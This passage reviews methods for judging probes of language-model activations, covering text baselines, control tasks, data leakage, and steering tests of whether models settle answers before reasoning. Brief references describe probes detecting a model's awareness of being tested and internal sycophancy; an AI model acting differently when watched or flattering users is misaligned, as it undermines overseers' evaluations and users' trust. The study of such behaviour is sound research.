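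Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and gave a wrong answer to 402. For the 549 questions it failed, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted whether it would refuse or make something up. Always predicting a made-up answer would be right 73.2% of the time. Kazei compared the probe with a stronger baseline, the best of four text baselines, some of which also used the question's subject area and expected difficulty. The probe beat it by 7.4 percentage points. The margin was 16.3 points with Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 with Llama 3.2 3B, the latter within the variation between test folds.

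Llama's small margin probably doesn't mean that its activations contain less information about refusals. When Llama failed a question about events after its training data ended, it refused 97.5% of the time, and nearly all such questions name a year, so the text alone is almost enough to predict a refusal. Qwen's refusals were also all on such questions. When Kazei restricted the test to those questions, Qwen's margin rose to 9.6 points, so the probe was detecting more than recent dates.

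The test leaves out every question the model got right, which nobody could do in advance without an answer key, so these margins don't measure fidelity on ordinary questions. Kazei also compares the best of 29 layers with the best of only four baselines, which slightly favours the probe, and warns against reading anything into margins of a couple of points.

Probes for correctness gained much less on Qwen. They beat the best text baseline by at most 3.0 points, and on obscure questions they scored 2.5 points below it. Kazei's explanation is that refusing is something the model does, so its late activations have to encode it, whereas correctness also depends on the world. I find this plausible, but it can't be the full explanation, because on PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama's correctness probe beat the text baselines by 24.9 points, while Qwen's beat them by 4.4.

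A text-only classifier should get all the text that the activations could reflect. This matters most for probes run on text the model wrote. Abdelnabi and Salem reported 95.1% accuracy for a probe that detects when a model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested. *PRISM* (2026) describes a word-count classifier that reached 96.5% on the same sentences. Its strongest features included the words "test" and "hypothetical". In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier given the responses came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes on Gemma and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama.

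Word counts miss a lot of meaning, so an embedding model is a stronger test. It turns a whole text into one vector, and a classifier is trained on that vector. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a paper on predicting later events in stories, uses embeddings of 3,072 numbers and cuts the text off at the character where the activations were read. A probe counts as better only if it significantly beats two different embeddings of the text, after a correction for multiple tests.

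Even then, the result is an advantage over those particular embeddings and classifiers. It can't show that the text lacks the information. With the model's weights fixed, the prompt $x$ determines the prompt's activations $h(x)$, so the activations can't contain more information about the output $y$ than the prompt does:

$$I(y; h(x)) \le I(y; x).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A perfect text-only predictor exists in principle, since one could run a copy of the model. A text baseline measures how much of the output one can predict from the text with little compute.

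### Predicting from another model's activations

A different language model's activations on the same question may also show how hard the question is. Ashuach and colleagues used this to test whether models have private information about their own correctness. For each of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they trained several probes to predict whether that model would answer correctly. One probe was trained on the model's own activations at the last token of the question, others on the activations of the other two models, and another on an embedding model. They used three factual datasets and two mathematical ones.

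On the full test sets, probes on a model's own activations generally had no advantage over outside probes. The outside probes did just as well in mathematics, and on factual questions for two of the three models. For the third, Gemma, AUROC was about 0.02 higher when the probe used its own activations. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so they may simply represent questions better.

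Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding an advantage of probing a model's own activations over another model's. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe that correctly predicts from Llama's activations whether Llama will be right will therefore usually be right about Qwen too. They kept the trained probes but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The advantage appeared in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but there was still none in mathematics.

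The factual advantage is about 5%, which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. It is a share of the gap that the best outside probe left to a perfect score. When Qwen3-32B was added as a further outside model, the differences in AUROC were between 0.015 and 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance, so the outside probe must have scored

$$1 - \frac{0.034}{0.068} = 0.50,$$

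and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. The same calculation for the other combinations puts the models' own probes between 0.50 and 0.57. These are averages over layers, and at the best layers the range is about 0.53 to 0.59. So the private information seems to be real, but on the questions where it matters these probes are only slightly better than guessing.

This subset also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. Llama's activations may contain information about whether Llama will be right. During training, Llama being right usually suggested that Qwen would be right too, but on this subset it always means that Qwen is wrong. Part of the measured gap could therefore come from outside probes doing worse than they would without this information. An embedding model is a more neutral comparison here because it doesn't answer the questions. The null result for mathematics also deserves some caution,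 because one of the two datasets, GSM1K, had only 142 to 216 questions in this subset per pair of models.

Much of what correctness probes detect seems to be familiarity with a topic. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns, gave that list to the model and trained probes on the resulting activations. On the factual datasets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' margin above an AUROC of 0.5. On the GSM1K word problems they kept none of it, as one would expect if a problem's difficulty depends little on the people and things it mentions.

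**These numbers are about correctness, so they don't measure how well another model's activations would predict outputs.** The problem of agreement still applies, because two models that both answer a question correctly give the same answer. If two models are both right on 70% of questions and make the same mistake on another 8%, copying one model's answers predicts the other's with a fidelity of 0.78, without a probe.

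The remedy also applies to fidelity, except that the informative questions are now those on which the two models gave different answers. In a yes/no task, these are the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. With four options, they also include questions that both models got wrong with different answers. I expect a model's own activations to have a larger advantage on these questions than they did for correctness, at least in late layers, because those layers produce the answer.

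### Predicting from the model's own probabilities

If the model answers immediately after the prompt, the option with the highest output probability at the prompt's last token always matches its greedy answer. A probe at that token with a fidelity of 0.95 is therefore worse than this baseline, which needs no training.

A high score from the last layer means especially little in this situation. Apart from a normalisation step, a language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final vector $h$ by a fixed vector for that token. The model prefers A to B when

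$$(u_A - u_B) \cdot h > 0,$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the vectors for the two letters. This is already a linear probe, and a perfect one. Sion recorded Gemma's choice between A and B by comparing exactly these two scores, and linear probes at the same token recovered the choice with an accuracy of about 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the layer. The result is a useful check that the recording worked, but predicting the choice that way has no practical value.

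Output probabilities are also a strong baseline for predicting correctness. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) showed four models medical questions with a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct. Their probes beat two common measures of uncertainty: agreement between repeated samples, by 6 to 11 points of AUROC, and the entropy of the generated tokens, by 13 to 31 points. But the probability the model gave to "Yes" did about as well as the probe on the two larger models and was only 4 to 5 points behind on the two smaller ones. This baseline would have been perfect if the probes had been predicting the model's yes or no instead of the truth.

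A probe can be more useful when the model writes a chain of thought before answering. The probabilities at the end of the prompt are then for the first word of the reasoning, not for the answer. The closest equivalent to reading the answer's probabilities is forced answering, where the researcher makes the model answer immediately.

### Two studies of decisions

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation, reasoned about it and decided whether to speak or stay silent. The probes predicted the model's own decision, whether or not it was a good one. A TF-IDF classifier given the prompt had an AUROC of 0.631. The probe's AUROC was 0.664 before the reasoning began, stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three quarters of the way through, and reached 0.976 at the end.

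The early scores differ little from the text baseline of 0.631, although against the usual baseline of 0.5 they would look like evidence that the model had partly settled on an answer. But with 196 cases, and only about 59 in each test set, the experiment could easily miss a true early advantage of several hundredths. The conversations were also cut down to three lines. On full conversations, the probe did somewhat better than the text baseline even before the reasoning started.

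The score of 0.976 has a different problem, because the text baseline was not given the reasoning. By the end of its reasoning, the model may have written that it should stay silent, and a word-count classifier given that text might do just as well. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at this point may be recovering what the model has just written. The comparison is therefore much better evidence that the decision was hard to predict early on than that the activations add information at the end.

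The data also contained a shortcut. The cases that called for speaking came from specially written scenarios, while many of the others came from ordinary dialogue, so a probe trained on the mixture could succeed by detecting the source. The figures above come from tests within one type of scenario at a time. This restriction brought the early scores down close to the text baseline.

The numbers in Sion's main experiment, 0.020 for the probe and 0.195 for a baseline, are not fidelity scores, so they don't show that the probe predicts Gemma's choices badly. Gemma had to choose between two paths through a small network of states described in the prompt. The probe had to identify, from six candidates, the second state on the path Gemma did *not* choose, and it scored only if it was right in both of two matched versions of the puzzle. Independent random guesses would be right in both versions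 in 1 of 36 cases, or 0.028. The baseline used seven features of the text plus Gemma's actual choice, so it isn't a text-only baseline and it would make no sense to use it to predict that choice.

The probe's failure doesn't show that the activations lacked the information either. In follow-up tests, the same type of probe couldn't identify even states that were printed in the prompt, because it represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its label. A version that used the candidates' activations from within the prompt scored 0.688 on development data. But a control scored higher, at 0.818, by identifying the chosen state and then naming the other, since only two states were possible at that depth.

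An early draft of the task had an even simpler shortcut. In all 300 pilot puzzles, the state the probe was supposed to find had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A word-count classifier would probably have missed both shortcuts, so it's worth looking for a one-line rule that predicts the label before relying on a general-purpose baseline.

### Testing a probe on arbitrary labels

A probe may also owe part of its score to its own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that read ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. They called this a control task. The random tags mean nothing, so a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its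 tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger network look equally good on the real task, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

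*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task may be too easy to be a fair comparison, because it always gives a word like "love" the same tag, even though the word can be a noun or a verb in real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task's random tags dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so the probe isn't necessarily the cause of low selectivity.

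The control needs adapting for probes that predict answers. Words recur between training and test data, but questions shouldn't, so a probe trained on a random label for each question will score at chance on the test data. The labels have to be tied to something that does recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses positions in the reasoning. It shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so that each position keeps its success rate. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the control probes in all 50 cases. The average gap was 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, at 0.284, with Llama 3.1 8B.

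One could train a control probe on the model's answers after shuffling them among questions built from the same template. This probe can still score well by recognising the template, much as a probe trained on pooled datasets can by recognising which dataset a question came from. If the control probe scores 0.90 this way, a real probe that scores 0.92 has learned very little beyond the template.

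### A gain where there is nothing to gain

Researchers often try to show that activations add something by training one classifier on the baseline's features and another on the same features plus the activations. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found that this comparison can show a gain that doesn't exist. The paper's probes predicted whether an image classifier was correct. The baseline was the classifier's confidence, and the additional features were "routing signals", numbers that describe how the network processed an image internally.

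A control experiment kept the real confidence scores and routing signals but replaced the labels with random ones, drawn from probabilities that depended only on the confidence scores. The routing signals therefore could not contain any information about the labels beyond what the confidence scores provided. Small neural networks still showed a gain from the routing signals in 308 of 600 tests, while linear probes never showed one.

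The false gains came from a default setting that stopped training when accuracy on validation data stopped improving. The comparison used log loss and the Brier score, which depend on the exact probabilities, and a classifier can reach its best accuracy long before its probabilities are accurate. In runs of fixed length, choosing by accuracy gave the baseline's version from epoch 18 on average, while choosing by log loss would have given epoch 56. For the probe with routing signals, the corresponding epochs were 37 and 42, so it was mainly the baseline that was undertrained. When Liang and colleagues chose by log loss from the same training runs, the false gains fell from 50 out of 120 to none. In a second implementation, replacing the routing signals with pure noise had produced 80 false gains out of 120, and these disappeared too.

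The corrected comparison misses small effects. With an artificial signal worth about 0.005 in log loss, it detected the signal in none of 20 attempts in each of two settings. A permutation test, which compares the real gain with the gains from plausibly reassigned routing signals, detected the same signal in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other.

Even with good training settings, a gain from adding features can be misleading. Liang and colleagues give an example where a score $O$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the classifier is correct 73% of the time when $O$ is −1 or 1 but 50% of the time when it is 0. Logistic regression on $O$ can only produce probabilities that rise or fall steadily with $O$, so the best it can do is predict about 65% for every value. Adding $O^2$ as a feature makes its probabilities exactly right, even though $O^2$ can be computed from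 $O$. Similarly, activations can make a prediction easier for a linear classifier without containing any information that isn't already in the prompt.

The same audit would be easy to apply to fidelity. It would involve fitting the text baseline, sampling artificial outputs from its probabilities, and running the whole comparison on those outputs. Any apparent advantage from the activations would then be false, because the outputs were generated from the text alone.

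### When test questions leak into training

All these comparisons assume that the test questions are new. If a dataset contains paraphrases, questions from one template or several runs of the same question, a random split will put closely related examples in both the training and test sets.

Repeated runs are the clearest case. Suppose a researcher runs the model ten times on each question and randomly assigns 80% of the runs to training. The chance that none of the other nine runs of a test question are in the training data is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. A probe that reads only the prompt gets identical activations for all ten runs, so it can score close to the ceiling by memorising the usual answer to each question.

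Questions about the same person can similarly inflate a probe's score when they appear in both the training and test data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares ways of detecting false answers on a dataset with several questions per scientist. For a small neural network reading Llama's activations, the AUROC was 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 with a grouped split, which kept all questions about a person on the same side. A competing method's AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. On Mistral, the leak reversed the ranking. The network scored 0.867 to the other method's 0.846 with the random split, but 0.681 to 0.824 with the grouped split.

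Leakage can also push a score below chance. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) consists of pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. With a random split, a test example often had its partner in the training set, and the probe tended to give it the partner's label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, compared with 0.56 when the split kept pairs together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports both inflated and below-chance scores in its own first version. One probe scored 84.5% because the test set contained mirror images of training examples, and another scored 21.75% because 74% of the test replies had a partner with the opposite label in the training set.

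Overlap between training and test data sometimes has little effect on the score. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem in the same split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 for any of five models. *PRISM* found 194 of 685 positive test examples word for word in the training data of the probe it examined, but removing such duplicates and keeping paired prompts together only lowered its own text classifier's score from 96.5% to 96.0%. A probe with thousands of inputs could be affected more.

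Related examples, such as those from the same question, template, person or pair, should stay on the same side of the train-test split. Kirin splits by question, and Mishra and colleagues keep the correct and incorrect versions of each medical fact together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* recommends counting how many of these groups appear on both sides, and the count has to be zero.

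## What a high score shows about how the model reaches its answer

Suppose a probe at the end of the prompt beats the majority and text-only baselines and also predicts most of the model's mistakes. It is tempting to conclude that the model made up its mind before it started reasoning. That conclusion mixes up three claims:

- **The answer is decodable.** A probe can predict it from the activations.
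- **The model has settled on the answer.** The reasoning still to come won't change it.
- **The activations cause the answer.** Changing what the probe reads would change what the model says.

High fidelity is evidence that the answer is decodable, but much weaker evidence that the model has already settled on it, because an answer can be predictable before the model has worked it out. A teacher may know which pupils will get a sum right before they have done it. Similarly, a probe can pick up features of a question that reliably lead the model's reasoning to "yes". Rerunning the model from the same point doesn't show whether it had already settled on its answer, since reliable reasoning also gives the same answer every time.

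Interfering with the model's reasoning reveals more about how it reaches its answer than a high probe score does. A researcher can cut the reasoning short and force an answer, or replace it with an argument for a different answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks how the predicted answer changes as the model writes more tokens, which at least shows when the answer stops changing.

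Causation requires changing the activations. The usual method is steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. The added vector should change the answer more often than an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes an experiment with Gemma in which a probe could read a quantity from the activations but steering failed to control the behaviour. (In the last layer, right before the answer, the activations trivially cause it. The claim is only interesting for earlier ones.)

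### Answers predicted before any reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested all three claims on five models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models had to judge sentences about sports, spot anachronisms (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), check simple logical deductions and judge whether an action is socially acceptable. The researchers applied difference-of-means probes to the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and scored them by AUROC, the share of yes–no pairs ranked correctly.

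The score to beat is that of an answer key, which equals the model's accuracy when yes and no answers are equally common and errors are spread evenly between them:

| Model | Anachronisms: key | Probe | Logic: key | Probe | Sports: key | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.772 | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.688 | 0.764 | 0.924 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.878 | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.956 |
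| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.672 | 0.988 | 0.676 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.808 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.788 | 0.996 | 0.832 | 0.690 | 0.810 | 0.903 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.778 | 0.870 | 0.961 |

The results on social acceptability resemble those on anachronisms, with every probe scoring at least 0.993 and every model between 81% and 89% accurate. On logic, three of the five probes predict the model's answers less well than the answer key does. The score of 0.878 for Gemma 2 9B is no evidence that the probe predicts the model's mistakes.

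Beating the answer key isn't quite enough, because a probe can do so by detecting difficulty. Imagine a probe that always leans toward the true answer, but leans less on the questions the model will get wrong. It then misorders a pair only when the model is wrong on both questions. With an error rate of $e$, its AUROC is

$$1 - e^2,$$

which is 0.985 for Gemma 2 9B on anachronisms. The actual probe scored 0.999. All ten probes for anachronisms and social acceptability exceed this stricter limit, and none of the probes for sports or logic do.

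Even the stricter limit depends on errors being spread evenly. If nearly all of a model's mistakes were of one kind, such as answering "yes" when the correct answer is no, a truth probe with finely graded scores could approach an AUROC of 1, because AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff. Measuring fidelity on only the questions the model gets wrong, with a fixed cutoff, would be a more direct test. Still, the anachronism results are strong evidence that the models' own answers are decodable, because the probe ranks Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers almost perfectly even though the model gets a third of these questions wrong.

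Cox and colleagues think the probes score low on logic because the models work out those answers while reasoning. This explanation fits Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy on logic rises from 65.4% to 89.6% when it can reason. It fits Gemma 2 2B less well, since reasoning doesn't help that model and its probe still reaches only 0.688. A small model that is partly guessing may give different answers on different runs, which would limit how well any probe could predict them.

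### Taking the reasoning away

Cox and colleagues tested whether the models had settled on an answer before reasoning by replacing the reasoning with "..." in 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. The models could usually give the same answer without the reasoning, which is better evidence of an early answer than the probe scores are.

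One of the exceptions was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52% of answers changed even though the probe's AUROC was 0.956. The probe could predict the model's answer after reasoning, but the model often answered differently without reasoning. This doesn't prove that the model was undecided, because the strange "..." may have affected its answers, but it does show that a high score can't replace the test.

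Cox and colleagues also had GPT-5 edit each model's reasoning so that it supported the wrong answer without stating it. This changed between 52% and 78% of answers on anachronisms, where the probes were nearly perfect, but only 10% to 38% on social acceptability. They conclude that the models form an answer early but that changing the reasoning can still change it, and they rightly treat when an answer forms and whether it can change as separate questions. The models weren't ignoring their written reasoning on anachronisms, since editing it changed more than half of their answers.

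### Steering toward the other answer

The steering test used the probe's own direction, $w$. If $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, the steered vector is

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w.$$

Cox and colleagues applied this at every token after the prompt, with $\alpha$ up to 20 in either direction, on questions the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they used random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$, drawing a new one for each of 50 questions.

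For every model and task, steering along $w$ flipped more answers than steering along random vectors. But strong random vectors also flipped up to about half of the answers, as you would expect if the model were just guessing. The gap was clearest in the two largest models, mainly because random vectors affected them less.

Some flipped answers rested on false premises. One model, pushed toward "yes" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated correct premises and drew the opposite conclusion. Cox and colleagues see the coherent false arguments as a sign that steering changes the answer without wrecking the reasoning. This is only partly convincing, because strong steering often did damage the reasoning. In a sample of 200 flipped responses that GPT-5-mini classified, 47 were coherent arguments from false premises, 40 drew the wrong conclusion from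 true premises, and 108 had both faults.

The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may come from pushing the model directly toward the word "yes" or "no", without involving an earlier decision. Switching the steering off before the answer would separate this direct effect from any effect on an earlier decision, but Cox and colleagues leave that test to future work. The results support a causal role for the direction, but they don't show that it acts through a decision made before the reasoning.

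GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, gave a different result. Its probe for anachronisms scored above 0.9, but steering had a negligible effect compared with the random vectors.

### Tool calls

Esakkiraja and colleagues asked the same questions about a model's decision to call an external tool. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first reasoning token, AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations and above 0.95 in three. Scores dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and were nearly perfect by the end. The earliest prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time. If the models called tools on 57% of questions, the rate in the When2Call answer key, two unrelated sets of predictions would agree only about half the time.

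It is less clear that these scores reveal a decision. Some prompts may offer no tools, and others offer tools that don't fit the request, so much of the model's behaviour is probably predictable from the prompt. The BFCL test also combines a set of questions where the tools are irrelevant with a set where a tool solves the problem. A probe that only distinguished the two sets would score well whenever the model called tools only when they helped. A text-only baseline would show how much of the 0.95 can be explained by the prompt alone.

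The steering results are stronger evidence. Each test used 100 new examples per direction, and the shares of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting were:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues summarise the range of flip rates as 7% to 79%. A comparison vector of similar size, taken from an unrelated true/false task, flipped nothing, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the flips. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally declined, but when steered toward calling a tool, it turned the volume up to 100.

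The effect of steering was usually larger when Qwen reasoned first. On When2Call, steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. If the decision were complete before the reasoning, the difference would probably be smaller. Perhaps steering also works by changing what the model writes, or has more tokens to act on.

### The best probe and the best steering vector can differ

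The tool-call experiment used logistic regression for prediction but a difference of means for steering, and the two methods can give quite different directions. Suppose one activation contains the answer plus some noise, and another contains only the same noise. A good probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so it gives a large weight to an activation that has nothing to do with the answer. The difference of means leaves that activation out, because its average is the same for both answers.

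Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this with a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects heavily for that variation, as a good probe does, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means. To keep the comparison fair, they scaled the vectors so that each disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

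For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering vector in any of three models. Directions closer to the difference of means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. Successful steering with the difference of means, as in the tool-call experiment, shows that the activations contain something causal, but it doesn't show that the direction the logistic probe reads is causal.

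In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the activations instead of adding to them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, to find which features a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B relied on. They then ranked the same features by how strongly Gemma's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

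Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's output flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The first result is partly expected, since those features were selected because the output responded to them. The 6% result is more informative, and it suggests that much of what a probe reads can be information the model hardly uses for its answer.

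### Following the answer through the reasoning

Boppana and colleagues looked for the point in a long reasoning text where the final answer becomes available. At each step, they compared their attention-pooling probe with forced answering and with the second language model, the text monitor. For forced answering, they cut the text off, inserted an end to the reasoning and the start of an answer, and read the probabilities of the four answer letters. They told the monitor not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text didn't point to an answer.

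For both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, forced answering showed the same contrast between the two benchmarks as the probe. On MMLU-Redux it was accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor, but on GPQA-Diamond it started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how the accuracies of the probe and the monitor rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was much weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

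The early gap on MMLU-Redux shows only that the reasoning hasn't yet revealed the answer. The monitor wasn't allowed to guess, so the answer may still have been easy to predict from the question. A capable model that answered the question itself would probably match many of DeepSeek-R1's answers on an easy benchmark.

Forced answering is better evidence here than a probe's score. If a model gives its eventual answer when interrupted at the start, it evidently didn't need the rest of the text to find that answer. Forced answering also strengthens the GPQA-Diamond result. The probes for that benchmark were trained on MMLU-Redux questions, so their low early scores could partly be a failure to transfer. Forced answering needs no training, and it showed the same gradual rise.

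In two smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy of forced answering fell in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe's did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that an interrupted model may rely too heavily on whatever it was just working on. Being interrupted mid-reasoning is also unusual for a model.

Averaged over all positions in the text, the attention-pooling probe matched 88.0% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on MMLU-Redux. A linear probe reading one token at a time matched 31.9%, and an attention-pooling probe trained on random labels matched 28.2%, about what guessing would give. The 88.0% average includes positions near the end, where the answer is easy to read, so it doesn't measure accuracy at the start.

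A probe can be confident in an answer that the model later abandons. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked about a piece of Python code, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and its text and the probe's prediction both switched to another answer. Such changes seem to be less common when the probe is confident throughout. In 215 of 522 responses, its confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. These responses contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or corrections per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

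**The early-stopping result measures accuracy, not fidelity.** Boppana and colleagues scored the probe's early answers against the correct ones, so the 97% of accuracy they kept doesn't measure how often the probe agreed with the model. The same is true of Ashok and May's savings. In one of the GPT-OSS tests, the probe's answers were more accurate than the model's, which is useful in practice but means that some of them must have differed from the model's.

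### Reading the next option instead of the final answer

A model that weighs several options names them as it reasons. Just before it writes "B", its activations have to contain whatever produces that "B", even if it later rejects B and chooses D. A probe applied in the middle of the reasoning might therefore detect the option the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested this by training two probes of the same type on the same activations, one to predict the next option mentioned and the other to predict the final answer.

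Their main task was a set of synthetic puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the prompt, in the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. They kept the responses in which the model answered correctly but mentioned a wrong candidate before it first named the correct one. The probes read the token immediately before that wrong candidate. The two targets always differ there, so the same prediction can't be correct for both.

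| Model | Responses | Next mention | Baseline | Final answer | Baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 353 | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 308 | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

The baseline for the next mention is higher because the correct candidate is never the one mentioned, which leaves one fewer to guess from. Subtracting the baselines gives Qwen a gap of

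$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

in favour of the next mention. The final answer's small margin may not mean much either. A probe that detects the next candidate and rules it out would already be right about 23% of the time.

The probe's accuracy at different tokens also supports this. Sixteen tokens before Qwen first wrote its answer in the conclusion, the probe predicted that answer 18% of the time, which is chance level. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the answer and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. Testing the probe only on the token right before the answer would have given a high score, but that score wouldn't show whether Qwen had decided early.

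Han and colleagues also tested whether the probe could have detected a final answer if the activations had contained one. They added the correct candidate's own vector to the activations at a tenth of full strength, which raised the rate at which the probe found the answer from 22% to 32%. So the probe can detect such a signal at least some of the time, although a real one might take a different form.

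### The opposite result on MMLU

A second experiment had the opposite result. As Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, attention-pooling probes read all of the reasoning so far, as in Boppana and colleagues' work. One probe predicted the next answer letter the model would mention, and another predicted its final answer. Han and colleagues scored both at every point where those two letters differed. Over 467 questions, the next-letter probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 23 points, and the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 points.

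This probe also passed the most important test of fidelity. On the 102 questions Qwen got wrong, it predicted Qwen's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time. Some of these predictions came after Qwen had mentioned its choice, but the probe was 40 points above its baseline even before Qwen had mentioned any answer letter.

The reason the two experiments disagree is unknown, because they differed in model, task, positions and type of probe. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next mention did not train properly on the puzzles, so the comparison is incomplete. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU also favoured the final answer. The same model had shown the opposite pattern on the puzzles, so model size is an unlikely explanation.

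Their interventions also had mixed results. Steering changed none of 400 answers, even when applied right where the model writes its answer, so the test failed its own check and they drew no conclusion from it. In another test, they replaced the whole activation vector before one candidate's name with the vector from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% for a vector from a random position, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This test was exploratory, and a vector taken from just before a name should be expected to produce that name. Still, it illustrates how activations can control what the model writes next while having almost no effect on its final answer.

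### Which earlier conclusions are affected

The problem is most serious for probes that read the middle or end of the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues found high scores at the end of the reasoning, just before a tool call, but a probe would be expected to score well there if the text has already stated the decision or is about to. The problem affects their scores from before the reasoning less, because the model usually doesn't begin by naming its choice. The same is true of the scores from Cox and colleagues, who read only that position. Even before the reasoning, though, a probe can predict an answer that the model hasn't settled on.

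The MMLU experiment mostly supports Boppana and colleagues' interpretation. A similar probe on similar questions tracked the final answer, even when the model was about to mention another option. Their measurements are still valid, and forced answering supports the idea that the answer was available early on MMLU-Redux. They lack a probe at the same positions that predicts which option the model will mention next, but one would be easy to add.

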